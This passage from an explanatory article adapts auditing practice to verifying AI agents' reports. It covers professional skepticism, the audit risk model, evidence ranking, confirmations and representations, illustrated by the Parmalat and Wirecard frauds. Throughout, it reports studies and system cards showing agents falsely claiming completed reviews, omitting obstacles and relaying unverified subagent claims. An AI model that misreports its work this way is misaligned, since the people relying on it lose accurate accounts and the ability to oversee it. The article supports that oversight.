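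Some of these errors are small enough to miss on a quick reading. One agent created four new task files and reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, when the true total was 10. Another agent ran a program that looks for faults in code, but filtered out all of its output except a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean", but that line can also appear when the program has found faults, and a later check did find one.

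Correcting a false report took work even after the user had caught it. In 286 cases that Yang and colleagues followed to the end, users sent an average of 4.3 further messages, and agents spent an average of 12.71 minutes responding and running tools. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, and a tenth of the cases took more than half an hour of recorded time. These times exclude the pauses in which users read, thought and typed, so the total time users spent is unknown. A model labelled 40.28% of the messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other sessions, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

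The researchers then built FaithDetector, a program that uses the model GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the records that preceded it. It splits the report into claims, looks for the patterns in the taxonomy, and gives a verdict and evidence for each claim. On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, it found 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and 90.93% of its flags were correct. The same model, when simply asked to find unfaithful claims, found 59.71%, and 78.75% of its flags were correct. These scores imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful.

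FaithDetector caught a report that described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a button to load more. One of its false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The agent had run the command successfully but had not looked for the file afterwards, and the human annotators still accepted the claim. The results may overstate the detector's accuracy, since the annotations could share its errors. Yang and colleagues recommend using the detector to help a human reviewer. Confident wording can also mislead automated judges.

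### What is known about newer models

These studies lag behind the models people now use. The coding sessions end in April 2026, and Tang and colleagues could not compare models because most of their logs did not record which one the developer was using. OverclaimBench covers the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 generations. For newer models, the main evidence comes from system cards, in which a model's developers describe its risks and how they tested it.

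Developers have begun to measure false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it saw in coding work.

OpenAI's latest results are mixed. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its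 coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which the company attributed to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that work, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench still had misleading reports.

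Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion. On an easy task, doing the work and reporting it go together. On a long or tedious one, claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it, and a grader who sees only the final report cannot tell whether it was done. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, agents are somewhat like managers whose pay depends on the accounts, and a delegator should expect the most trouble on the jobs that are most tedious to check.

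### Neutrality and presumptive doubt

Auditing standards require professional skepticism. ISA 200, the international standard on the auditor's overall objectives, defines it as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of possible misstatement and a critical assessment of evidence. Accounting researchers disagree about how much doubt an auditor should start with.

Under the neutral reading of professional skepticism, auditors assume neither honesty nor dishonesty and withhold judgement until the evidence favours one answer. *Development of a Scale to Measure Professional Skepticism* (Hurtt, 2010) uses this reading to build a questionnaire that measures traits such as a questioning mind and readiness to suspend judgement. Under presumptive doubt, auditors start by supposing that a claim may well be wrong and need stronger evidence to accept it than to reject it. *A Model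 and Literature Review of Professional Skepticism in Auditing* (Nelson, 2009) is closer to this view, because it describes a more skeptical auditor as one who sees a higher risk of error in the same information.

Whether a delegator starts from neutrality or presumptive doubt matters when the evidence is good but incomplete. Suppose the transcript shows the agent opening 950 of the 1,000 contracts, but the harness lost its records for the few minutes when the agent could have opened the rest. A neutral delegator might accept that the agent opened them all, since most of the evidence supports that and none contradicts it. A delegator who starts from presumptive doubt would ask for evidence about the remaining 50.

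Auditing standards generally require an open mind, but auditors must presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue unless they can justify setting that presumption aside. The presumption reflects doubt about a kind of claim that has often proved false, not about the character of the particular managers.

ISA 240 (Revised), the updated international standard on fraud, applies to audits of accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It requires auditors to design and perform their procedures without bias towards obtaining evidence that may support management's claims or towards excluding evidence that may contradict them. Auditors do not have to presume that a claim is false, but even if they think a sales figure is probably right, they must still take account of records that could show it is wrong.

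Delegators can combine the two readings, as the standards do. Presumptive doubt suits claims of completeness, since most of the large reviews in OverclaimBench were incomplete and most of the reports on those hid it. A claim that the agent created a particular file needs less doubt, because a false one is easier to expose. A delegator who rejected every report would have thrown away the work from the 366 of 1,140 runs in which the agent did touch every file. One who looked only for errors could mistake a harmless gap in the records for a false claim, as FaithDetector did with the installed file.

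Auditors seldom know how often managers' claims are false, because some frauds never come to light, so choosing between the two readings is partly a matter of temperament. Rates of false reports have been measured for agents, so a delegator can start from the rate for similar work and adjust it, for example after a recent problem. Tang and colleagues found that after a session with a problem of any kind, the next session in the same project had a problem 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one.

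### The audit risk model

Auditors turn their level of doubt into an amount of checking with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a serious error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's checks miss it as well. The auditor can influence only detection risk. So the auditor decides how much audit risk is acceptable, assesses the inherent and control risks, and works out how low the detection risk has to be. Many auditors use grades such as high, moderate and low instead of percentages, but the reasoning is the same.

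In the contract search, suppose the delegator will tolerate a 5% chance of mistaking an incomplete review for a complete one. Without other information, the delegator can use the OverclaimBench rate of 67.9% as an estimate of the inherent risk. If nothing checks the agent's work before it reports, the control risk is 100%. The detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.679, or about 7%, so the delegator's check must catch about 93 of every 100 incomplete reviews.

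A control would relax this. Suppose the harness lists the files the agent has not opened and sends it back to finish, and suppose this repairs half of the incomplete reviews. The control risk falls to 50%, and the delegator's own check may miss about 15%. Other starting rates also lead to different answers:

| Starting assumption | Risk before the delegator's check | Largest share of bad reports the check may miss |
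|---|---|---|
| Any incomplete review, all models in OverclaimBench | 67.9% | 7.4% |
| The same, with a control that repairs half of them | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| Only incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 54.6% | 9.2% |
| The same, GPT-5.6-luna only | 75% | 6.7% |
| The same, Claude Opus 5 only | 36% | 13.9% |
| Any unfaithful claim in a coding report, from Yang and colleagues | 37.2% | 13.4% |

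The third row may describe the delegator's problem better than the first, because an agent that admits it did not finish fools nobody. No one has measured these rates for contract searches, so the table's figures are not as precise as they look, but their rough size is useful. Under any of these assumptions, a quick look that would miss half of the bad reports is far too weak.

The formula gives the chance that any review the delegator receives is both incomplete and missed by the check. The delegator wants to know a different number, the chance that a report is wrong once it has passed the check. Of 100 large reviews, about 68 would be incomplete. A check that misses 7.4% of the incomplete ones lets 5 through, along with the 32 complete ones if it never rejects good work. The delegator then accepts 37 reviews, of which 5, or 13.5%, are incomplete.

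To keep incomplete reviews down to 5% of the accepted ones, the check could miss only about 2.5% of the incomplete reviews. The gap between the two standards grows with the starting risk, so it matters little to an auditor whose clients' accounts are mostly sound but a great deal to someone whose agent leaves most large reviews unfinished.

The model also assumes that people check with the same care every time, and there is evidence that they don't.

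### How doubt wears off

An auditor who investigates an oddity and finds an innocent explanation has done the job properly, but supervisors do not always credit it. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) had auditors rate a colleague who had noticed an inconsistency in a client's figures and done extra work to follow it up. The raters gave lower marks when the work uncovered no misstatement than when it did, although the colleague could not have known the result in advance. Psychologists call this the outcome effect. Brazel and other co-authors found the same effect in a 2019 replication, and the remedy they tried did not remove it.

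An auditor who expects such a rating has a reason not to investigate the next oddity. A company that delegates work to agents can create the same incentive if it praises employees for finding errors and questions the hours they spend on checks that find nothing. Delegators who work alone can also become reluctant to check, because an afternoon spent confirming a correct report feels like a waste.

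Yet most checks would find nothing even if the checker never missed an error. At the rate Yang and colleagues measured, annotators would find no unfaithful claim in about 63% of reports. Five clean reports in a row would happen by chance about one time in ten. If only one report in ten were wrong, ten clean reports in a row would happen about 35% of the time. A clean run is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become reliable, and clean runs will get longer as agents improve, even while some reports are still wrong.

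People seem to give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, perhaps because they had switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. That is a sensible way to catch visible mistakes, but it works badly for false reports, because a report that leaves out a gap looks just like a report on work that has no gap.

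If developers came to doubt agents less, that would also distort the figures on agents' errors. Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected. They found 0.051 problems per user message in command-line sessions and 0.132 in code editors. The rate for all sessions fell over time, but the data cannot show whether this was because agents made fewer mistakes or because developers stopped looking closely.

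In 90.50% of the episodes, the problem only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust, and in only 11 did the agent do damage that was hard to reverse. The researchers attribute this partly to developers catching problems in time, and doubt that such close supervision can continue as people hand over longer tasks. Damage outside the code is already more common in command-line sessions, where it occurred in 7.82% of the episodes that harmed a system, compared with 1.60% in code editors.

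A false claim that the first reader misses may never be checked again. Yang and colleagues point out that whoever continues the work, a person or another agent, will usually read the report without retracing the actions behind it. They recommend checking routinely, not only when something looks suspicious, and checking hardest the claims on which the next decision depends. In the contract search, if the company is about to be sold, those are the claims about the 963 contracts without the clause. The delegator can choose these checks before the agent starts work, so that neither a confident report nor a long run of good ones makes them seem unnecessary.

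## Ranking the records that an agent's work leaves behind

After deciding how thorough a check has to be, a delegator has to choose which records to check the report against. In the contract search, the harness keeps a transcript, the company's mail gateway logs each outgoing email, the agent may keep a progress file, and some suppliers may write back. Auditors built their ranking for bank letters and sales ledgers, so it has no entry for a harness transcript. A delegator can still apply it by going back to the reasons behind it and asking four questions about each record.

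### Four questions about a record

- Who wrote it? The gateway software adds a line to its log because an email has passed through. The agent adds "notice sent to supplier 14" to its progress file because it has concluded that this happened, and the conclusion may be wrong.
- Who could have changed it afterwards? The answer depends on permissions. A log in a folder that the agent can edit is weaker than the same log on a server where the agent has no account, even if the agent has never touched either copy. A change need not be deliberate, since an agent that tidies a folder can overwrite a file by accident.
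- Did the delegator obtain it directly? Opening the gateway's log is better than reading an extract that the agent pasted into its report, because the agent chose the extract.
- What does it cover? A log of outgoing email contains nothing about telephone calls, and a log that starts at noon contains nothing about the morning.

Authorship, access and directness bear on reliability, while coverage is mostly a matter of relevance. The PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* (2021) gives auditors in the United States a similar list of factors, including the source's expertise, its ties to the company, whether it supplies original or adjusted data, and whether the auditor obtained the information directly. The PCAOB's staff add that a more complex process for extracting data leaves more room for error, and they tell auditors to weigh the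 factors in combination. An agent's sentence "the gateway log shows 37 deliveries" is weak on several of these factors, because the agent produced the figure by counting and the delegator received it from the agent rather than from the log.

The table applies the questions to the contract search, with the strongest records for most purposes at the top.

| Record | Who wrote it | Who could have changed it | Does the delegator get it directly? | What it covers |
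|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's reply to a message from the delegator | The supplier | Only the supplier, if the agent has no access to the mailbox | Yes | Whether that supplier received the notice |
| The mail gateway's log | The gateway software | The IT department | Yes, from the IT department | The time and recipient of every email that passed through the gateway |
| The signed contract in the legal department's archive | The company and the supplier | The legal department | Yes | The wording of that contract |
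| The harness transcript | The harness, which also copies down the agent's messages | Whoever runs the harness, and the agent if it can write to the place where the harness stores it | Yes, if the delegator opens the stored file | The agent's tool calls and their results during the session |
| A supplier's reply that the agent received and quotes | The supplier, if the quotation is accurate | The agent | No | Whether that supplier received the notice |
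| A progress file that the agent wrote | The agent | The agent | Only the agent's version of events | Whatever the agent wrote down during the work |
| The agent's final summary | The agent | The agent, until it sends the summary | Only the agent's version of events | The whole task, in general terms |

A transcript contains both tool results and the agent's own comments, and a delegator should grade them separately. When the agent opens a contract, the text that comes back is a tool result, which the agent did not write. If the agent then comments that the contract has no change-of-control clause, the harness records the comment faithfully, but it is still the agent's opinion. Smyth and colleagues relied on this difference when they used tool results to work out which files an agent had seen.

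A progress file is easy to overrate because it can look like a machine's log, with a timestamp on each line and a name such as "email_log", even though the agent wrote every line. It deserves slightly more weight than the final summary because the agent wrote it during the work and had less time to lose track. But if the file and the summary both give a count of 37 emails, the match doesn't independently confirm the number, because the agent wrote both.

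A record's place in the table also depends on the system's setup. An agent with administrator rights may be able to edit the transcript and perhaps the gateway's log, and both records then drop several rows. A delegator can often prevent this before the task starts by letting the agent send email but giving it no access to where the gateway stores its log. Changing the permissions after the work is too late for records that already exist.

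### How the order changes with the claim

The gateway's log is near the top of the table, but it is useless for checking whether the agent understood any of the contracts, because an email containing the wrong supplier's clause produces the same log entry as a correct one. The ranking of the records therefore depends on which claim is being checked.

| Claim | Best record to start with | Limits of the other records |
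|---|---|---|
| The 37 notices left the company | The gateway's log | A supplier's reply covers one notice |
| The suppliers received them | The suppliers' replies | The gateway's log shows at most that another mail system accepted each email |
| The agent opened all 1,000 contracts | The transcript, compared with the company's own list of contracts | The gateway's log and the suppliers' replies contain nothing about reading |
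| The 37 contracts contain the clause | The signed contracts | The transcript shows which text the agent saw and what it concluded, and the conclusion may be wrong |
| The agent left out clauses that only forbid a transfer of the contract | The agent's notes and messages, and then a few such contracts | No outsider recorded how the agent interpreted the instruction |

The transcript is better evidence than any outside record of what the agent opened. For the last claim, the best starting point is the agent's notes, one of the weakest records in the ranking, because no other record bears on it. In their 2021 guidance, the PCAOB's staff note that more relevant information from a less reliable source may need other information to supplement it. Here, supplementing the notes takes little work. The delegator reads in them that the agent ignored bans on transfer, opens some contracts that have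 such a ban and no other relevant clause, and checks whether they are on the list of 37.

A delegator can also settle a claim by comparing two records when neither is enough alone. For example, the delegator can compare the addresses in the gateway's log with those in the signed contracts. Neither record came from the agent, so an error in its list of addresses would not affect both.

### Outside records that reach the delegator through the agent

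Many useful records start outside the agent's control, but the agent then handles them. For example, an agent may download a delivery report from an email service or save a supplier's reply in the project folder. Auditors have the same difficulty with details of customers' payments, shipping documents and purchase orders, which outsiders create but the audited company receives first.

The PCAOB added a rule for this case, paragraph .10A of AS 1105. It applies to electronic information that a company received from an outside source and then gave to the auditor, and it takes effect for audits of fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Under the rule, the auditor first works to understand the source and how the company handled the information, including any changes, and then tests either the information or the company's controls over it.

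The PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (2025) includes a case in which a company's bank sends it a daily electronic feed of customers' payments. The auditor wants to compare recorded sales with these payments, because a payment is evidence that a sale took place. The auditor first learns that the company converts the feed into a format its accounting system can store, so the data the auditor receives are no longer exactly what the bank sent.

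For the second step, the auditor can pick some of the payments and look for them in the bank's statements. In the example they all match, so the auditor accepts the feed. The auditor can instead test the controls over how the company receives, converts and stores the data, and accept the feed if those controls work.

The bank statements in this example also reach the company electronically, through its online banking portal. The comparison is sound only because the auditor has already evaluated the statements under the same paragraph during the work on cash. Otherwise, the auditor would be comparing two files that had both passed through the company.

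The second step is not always necessary. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the regulator will not object if the auditor skips a separate test after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that the information was changed in a way that makes it unreliable. The auditor bases this conclusion on the risk of error, the importance of the information and the results of other work. In one of the staff's examples, the company receives invoices as PDF files from many unrelated vendors and stores them unaltered, and each invoice is a small part of a low-risk total. In another, the auditor compares a company's file of tax rates with the rates on the tax authorities' websites, which already shows whether the file is reliable.

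Suppose the contract agent sends its notices through an outside email service, downloads the service's delivery report, turns it into a spreadsheet and puts the spreadsheet in the project folder. In the first step, the delegator finds out which account the report came from and what the agent did to it. The transcript may contain the service's original response, which the delegator can compare with the spreadsheet. In the second, the delegator logs in to the email service and looks up some of the rows. Relying on controls instead would mean using a harness that saves each download, before the agent processes it, in a place where the agent cannot write.

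An agent is more likely to make an ordinary error than to forge a record. It might drop the rows for failed deliveries when it converts the report, or fill an empty field with a guess. The studies of agents' reports measured false claims about the work, not how often agents alter records, so a delegator has no figure to show that such errors are rare. The consequences of an error are a better guide to how much checking a record needs. An exchange rate looked up for a rough total needs little, but the delivery report needs a test if the company will rely on it to show that it gave notice in time.

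### External confirmation and who controls it

A delegator can avoid some of this trouble by asking the outsider directly, as auditors do in an external confirmation. The American rule for these confirmations is the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, whose current version applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB rewrote the old rule partly because of enforcement cases against firms that had broken its requirements, such as the requirement to keep control of the confirmation process.

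Control means that the auditor selects the items, sends the requests and receives the replies, with nobody from the company in between. If the company selected the items, it could leave out the ones it was worried about. If it sent the requests, the auditor would not know whether they had arrived or who had received them. If the replies came back through the company, it could change them. The auditor also has to send each request to someone who knows the answer, check the address, and consider any sign that the person has a reason to answer inaccurately.

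The standard gives several signs that someone may have intercepted or altered a message. A reply may come from an address other than the one on the request, lack a signature or other identification of the sender, or contain nothing to show that it answers the auditor's request. If the outsider sends the reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask for it again. A reply that never comes directly to the auditor counts as no reply, and so does an oral answer alone.

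Many confirmations now pass through an electronic service that connects auditors with banks. The auditor has to check whether the service has working controls against interception and alteration, and whether the company could override them. If the company could, the auditor is not allowed to use the service. For cash and most money that customers owe, the auditor has to confirm the balance or look directly at records kept by a knowledgeable outsider, except that customers' debts are exempt when experience suggests that neither is feasible. If a bank does not reply, the auditor may be able to view the account on the bank's secure website.

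The wording of the request also matters. If a form states the balance and asks the customer to agree, the customer can easily sign it without checking. A blank form, on which the customer fills in the balance, may give more reliable evidence but get fewer replies, because it takes more effort. Auditors can also ask for a reply only if the customer disagrees. Silence is then weak evidence, since the customer may have ignored the letter, and the PCAOB does not accept such requests as sufficient evidence on their own.

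A delegator can follow most of this with little work. The delegator can check the claim about the 37 notices by writing to some of the suppliers, using addresses from the signed contracts instead of the agent's list. "Which notices have you received from us this month?" is a better question than "Did you receive our notice of 3 December?", because a supplier cannot answer it by simply agreeing. The replies should go to a mailbox that the agent cannot open, because an inbox the agent manages is like an electronic service that the audited company can override.

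Confirmation is less suitable for the claim about the clauses. A supplier knows its own contract, but it has an interest in the answer because it benefits from a right to end the contract if the company changes hands. Asking the other 963 suppliers about change of control would also tell them that a sale might be coming. Reading the signed contracts avoids both problems.

### Parmalat and a forged bank letter

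The Parmalat fraud shows what can go wrong when outside evidence passes through the party under examination. At the end of 2002, the Italian dairy group's accounts showed €3.95 billion of cash and securities at Bank of America in New York, in the name of Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. The account did not exist. In its complaint against Parmalat, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2003) alleged that Bonlat's auditors had certified its accounts on the basis of a forged confirmation.

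American Banker's *A Banker's Roadmap to the Parmalat Scandal* traces the letter's path. Bonlat told its auditor, Grant Thornton, that it had three accounts at the bank and authorised the firm to verify them. Grant Thornton reportedly prepared a request, but it was unclear whether the firm posted it or let the Parmalat subsidiary post it. Three months later a reply dated 6 March 2003 appeared on the bank's stationery. It listed deposits of $336 million, $849 million and $3.54 billion. The bank denied receiving the request, and the employee whose signature was on the letter denied signing it.

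The only signs that the bank had written the letter were the letterhead and signature, which were parts of the letter itself. It looked like the best kind of evidence, a written reply from a knowledgeable outsider, but independent evidence of its origin could have come only from how the request and reply were sent and received, which nobody could later reconstruct. The present American rule would have required the auditor to send the request and receive the reply directly.

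Grant Thornton exposed the forgery by sending the bank a genuine inquiry about the account on 17 December 2003. The bank replied the same day that Bonlat had no such account, according to the article *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) recounts that Consob, the Italian market regulator, had prompted the inquiry by asking the firm to find out whether the account was real. By then, the forged letter had gone unchallenged for nine months.

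Some of Parmalat's public figures had already looked odd. In December 2002 an analyst at the investment bank Merrill Lynch advised clients to sell the group's shares because it kept raising small, often complicated loans while reporting a growing pile of cash. The analyst had no access to the bank letter and did not need it. A delegator can make similar comparisons. If 37 suppliers have received a formal notice about their contracts, some will probably call to ask what it means. If nobody calls for two weeks, the delegator has reason to look again at the delivery records, however good the report looks.

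However, Ferrarini and Giudici report the allegation that two partners at Grant Thornton's Italian firm knew about the frauds at Parmalat, and suggested setting up Bonlat because they feared that Deloitte, the group's new main auditor, would discover the frauds. If that is true, stricter rules for sending confirmation letters would not have helped while those partners were in charge of the letters, because control over a confirmation is only useful if the person who has it is independent of the company.

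### Wirecard and the missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX, the country's main share index. According to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, Wirecard announced on 22 June 2020 that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing. An escrow account holds money that a third party looks after for someone else. The money was supposedly security for partner firms that processed card payments on Wirecard's behalf, and a trustee in Asia managed the accounts.

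After press reports questioned Wirecard's revenue, its supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) appeared in April, two months before Wirecard collapsed. For the years 2016 to 2018, the only evidence the investigators found for payments of about €1 billion into the escrow accounts was the trustee's own confirmations of the balances. They asked for bank statements but never received any. The explanation was that the trustee had ended its contract in late 2019 and no longer answered requests.

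KPMG compared the amounts in Wirecard's books with the balances that the trustee had confirmed to the company's auditor, and found no discrepancies. This was very weak evidence, because Wirecard had entered the trustee's new balance in its books as a single sum each quarter, so the two figures could hardly have differed. The confirmations also did not show individual payments, so KPMG could not match any payment to a partner firm's debt. KPMG could trace €85 million of payments in bank statements, but those statements came from Wirecard Bank, a company in the same group.

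The trustee was an outside firm, so a delegator who asked only whether the confirmations came from outside would have ranked them too high. Wirecard had appointed the trustee, and gave KPMG no evidence of having first assessed the firm's reliability or possible conflicts of interest. The trustee was also reporting what was in accounts at a bank, so the bank would have been the better source. An outsider's report is weak evidence when the examined party chose the outsider and the outsider is passing on someone else's facts.

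The evidence for 2019 was more varied. A new trustee, a law firm recommended by the old one, had supposedly moved the money to two other banks. KPMG obtained electronic copies of account statements, which did not mention Wirecard. An employee at a branch of one bank told KPMG's investigators orally that the money belonged to Wirecard. Wirecard's auditor, EY, then passed on scans of confirmations from both banks that named Wirecard companies as the owners. KPMG still wanted replies sent directly from the departments that handle such inquiries, but had not received them when it finished its report, a delay attributed to the coronavirus pandemic. KPMG therefore declined to conclude that the confirmations were reliable.

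That caution proved right. The Philippine banks later told EY that the account statements it had seen were spurious, as Fortune (2020) reported, and OCBC Bank denied that Wirecard or its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account there. KPMG had also received forgeries when it requested documents from the company. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard’s former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), the former head of accounting admitted forging documents that the investigators had asked for about a €50 million payment, supposedly made from one of the escrow accounts, but he denied any part in the wider fraud.

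In September 2026 the judges in the criminal case said former chief executive Markus Braun's claim to be a victim of the fraud was baseless, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The verdict on him and two co-defendants is due on 14 January 2027, Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) reports.

One direct question to a real bank was enough at Parmalat, whereas the Wirecard investigators had statements, scans and an oral assurance that seemed to agree, but still no direct reply. An agent can produce a similar set of matching records without intending to deceive. Suppose the contract agent delegates sending the notices to a subagent, which reports success. The agent passes on the subagent's message, adds a table of 37 deliveries made from that message, and saves a note in the project folder. The delegator now has three records that agree, but all of them depend on the subagent.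 The gateway's log would be better evidence than all three.

### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

Companies that run agents increasingly have access to software that makes it hard to change a record without leaving a trace, but these tools address only part of the problem. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) sets out what each kind of technical protection can support and what it leaves open. Several of these protections would be useful in the contract search.

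| Mechanism | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A hash, a short code computed from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does | The transcript is the same file whose hash someone stored earlier | Whether the contents are true or complete |
| A digital signature, made with a secret key | The holder of that key signed the record | Whether the signer was honest, or had permission to act |
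| An external anchor, which is a hash lodged with an outside service | The hash existed no later than the time at which the service recorded it | When the event itself took place |
| Sequence references, which link each entry to earlier ones | The declared order of the entries, and gaps in it | What caused what, and whether other events happened in parallel |
| A recorded approval | Someone recorded a particular approval under a particular policy | Whether that person understood the consequences |
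| A logger, the software that captures events | An event passed through the logging system | Whether every relevant event did |

None of these mechanisms shows that a statement is true. An agent can write "contract 512 has no change-of-control clause", and a system can hash, sign and anchor the sentence within a second. The delegator can then be confident that the agent wrote it and that nobody has altered it since, but the contract may still have the clause. Of the four questions, a hash helps answer who could have changed the record and a signature helps answer who wrote it, but neither affects what the record covers.

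Brömme proposes that anyone who relies on a record should state six things: the event, the property that the record is meant to establish, the mechanism, the assumptions, the limitation, and the threat it protects against. For the contract search, the event could be the agent's session, and the property could be that nobody has changed the transcript since the session ended. The mechanism is a hash that the harness sent to the IT department. The assumptions are that the hash arrived before anyone could edit the transcript and that the department has kept it safe. The limitation is that an unchanged transcript may be incomplete, and the threat is a later alteration. Writing this down takes a few minutes and helps keep readers from taking "verified" to mean more than it should.

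Brömme separates the integrity of a record from its completeness, as Zhao and colleagues do, and proposes a number for measuring coverage. It is the share of expected events for which a validated observation exists:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of events that should have left a record, and M is the number that did. N must come from something independent of the agent's records, such as a list of contracts or a rule about which actions the harness has to log. Suppose the company's own list has 1,000 contracts and the transcript shows that the agent opened 988 of them. C is then 98.8%, and the delegator knows that 12 are missing. If the delegator took N from the transcript instead, N and M would both be 988, and C would be 100% despite the missing contracts.

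Coverage does not account for unexpected actions. If the gateway's log shows all 37 expected notices, C is 100% even if the agent also sent a 38th email. Brömme also warns that no measure of this kind can rule out events outside the system.

An evidence system is weaker if the agents it observes control it, so Brömme would put the logging, the keys and the assessment under separate control. A small team could approximate this with separate keys, an observer who can only read the records, or an outside service. Capturing more records takes money, adds delay and means storing private information. Brömme's paper is a draft conceptual proposal. It includes no test on a working system and does not show that organisations catch more errors when they state their evidence this way. Its distinctions between mechanisms do not depend on such a test, because they follow from how hashes, signatures and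 logs work.

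## What the agent's own statements are worth

The agent's final summary ranked last among the records for the contract search, but auditors routinely collect the same kind of evidence. Near the end of every audit, they ask the company's senior managers to sign a letter confirming certain statements about the accounts. A delegator can ask an agent for something similar, but a favourable answer proves little.

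### Written representations

Managers sign statements for the auditor that ISA 580, the international standard, calls written representations. They always confirm that they have prepared the accounts as agreed, given the auditor all relevant information and recorded all transactions, and the auditor can add other points. Under the AUASB's *ASA 580 Written Representations* (2018), the Australian text that conforms with ISA 580, auditors must obtain these statements, but the statements are never enough evidence on their own for anything they cover. Even a reliable one does not reduce the other evidence the auditor has to gather.

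The American counterpart is AS 2805. Under an earlier edition, the PCAOB's *AU Section 333 Management Representations*, a statement from management can't replace a necessary check on an important matter. If something prevents the auditor from carrying out that check, the auditor must limit the opinion or decline to give one. In the contract search, if the legal department's archive is closed, the agent's assurance that its copies match the signed contracts can't replace comparing them.

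Auditors must obtain statements from management that they aren't allowed to rely on alone, partly because other evidence can't establish some facts. An auditor who has found no hidden ledger still can't conclude that management has handed over everything, and the AUASB text requires the auditor to ask. Intentions, such as a plan to close a division, can be just as hard to confirm from documents.

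Managers who are asked for a written statement may also consider the matter more carefully. The auditor may ask them to confirm that they first made suitable inquiries among their staff. The letter also makes the people who sign it responsible for the accounts. This last purpose does not apply to an agent, which has no legal liability, but the others do. The agent may be the only source on what it chose to leave out, and a specific question may reveal something that a general summary would not.

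Auditors learn most from the letter when managers refuse to give a representation or when other evidence contradicts one. After a refusal, the auditor has to reconsider the managers' integrity and the reliability of their other statements. If the refused representation is compulsory, the auditor cannot give an opinion on the accounts. If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor must try to resolve the conflict and, if that fails, reconsider how far to trust everything else management has provided.

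An honest exception is different from a refusal. The AUASB gives the example of managers who confirm they have provided all relevant information except records destroyed in a fire. The auditor can accept this statement as reliable but still has to work out how much the missing records matter. An agent that reports reading every contract except 12 unreadable scans has made the same kind of statement.

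### How much a claim of completeness adds

A delegator can measure what a claim is worth by comparing how often agents make it when it is true and when it is false. In the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, agents touched every file in 366 of 1,140 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of the other 774. If we make the most favourable assumption, that agents also claimed a complete review in all 366 complete runs, then 366 of the 775 claims would be true. Reading the claim would therefore raise the delegator's estimate of the chance of a complete review from 32% to 47%, so the review would still be more likely incomplete than complete.

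The general formula uses odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = chance of the claim if the work is complete ÷ chance of the claim if it is incomplete

Here the odds before the claim are 366 ÷ 774, or 0.47. The likelihood ratio is 100% ÷ 52.8%, or about 1.9. Multiplying the two gives odds after the claim of about 0.89, or a 47% chance that it is true. A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean the claim carried no information, because agents would make it equally often whether or not it was true.

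The true ratio is probably below 1.9, since some agents that read everything will not have said so. If only half of the complete runs included the claim, the ratio would be 0.95, and the claim would be very weak evidence that the agent had not read everything.

The ratio also depends on the model. The table gives the highest possible ratio for some of the models, again assuming that every complete run included the claim.

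| Model | Incomplete runs with a false claim of completeness | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Chance of a complete review before the claim | Highest chance after the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 53% | 1.9 | 32% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 74% | 1.4 | 47% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 1.7 | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 58% | 1.7 | 41% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 56% | 1.8 | 22% | 33% |
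| Grok-4.6 | 10% | 10.3 | 18% | 69% |

Grok's claims look much more informative, but the assumption is least plausible for Grok. When it hadn't read everything, its reports usually left out how much it had reviewed, and it may have done the same when it had read everything. Gemini 3.1 Pro never completed a review in its 40 runs, so all 22 of its claims were false.

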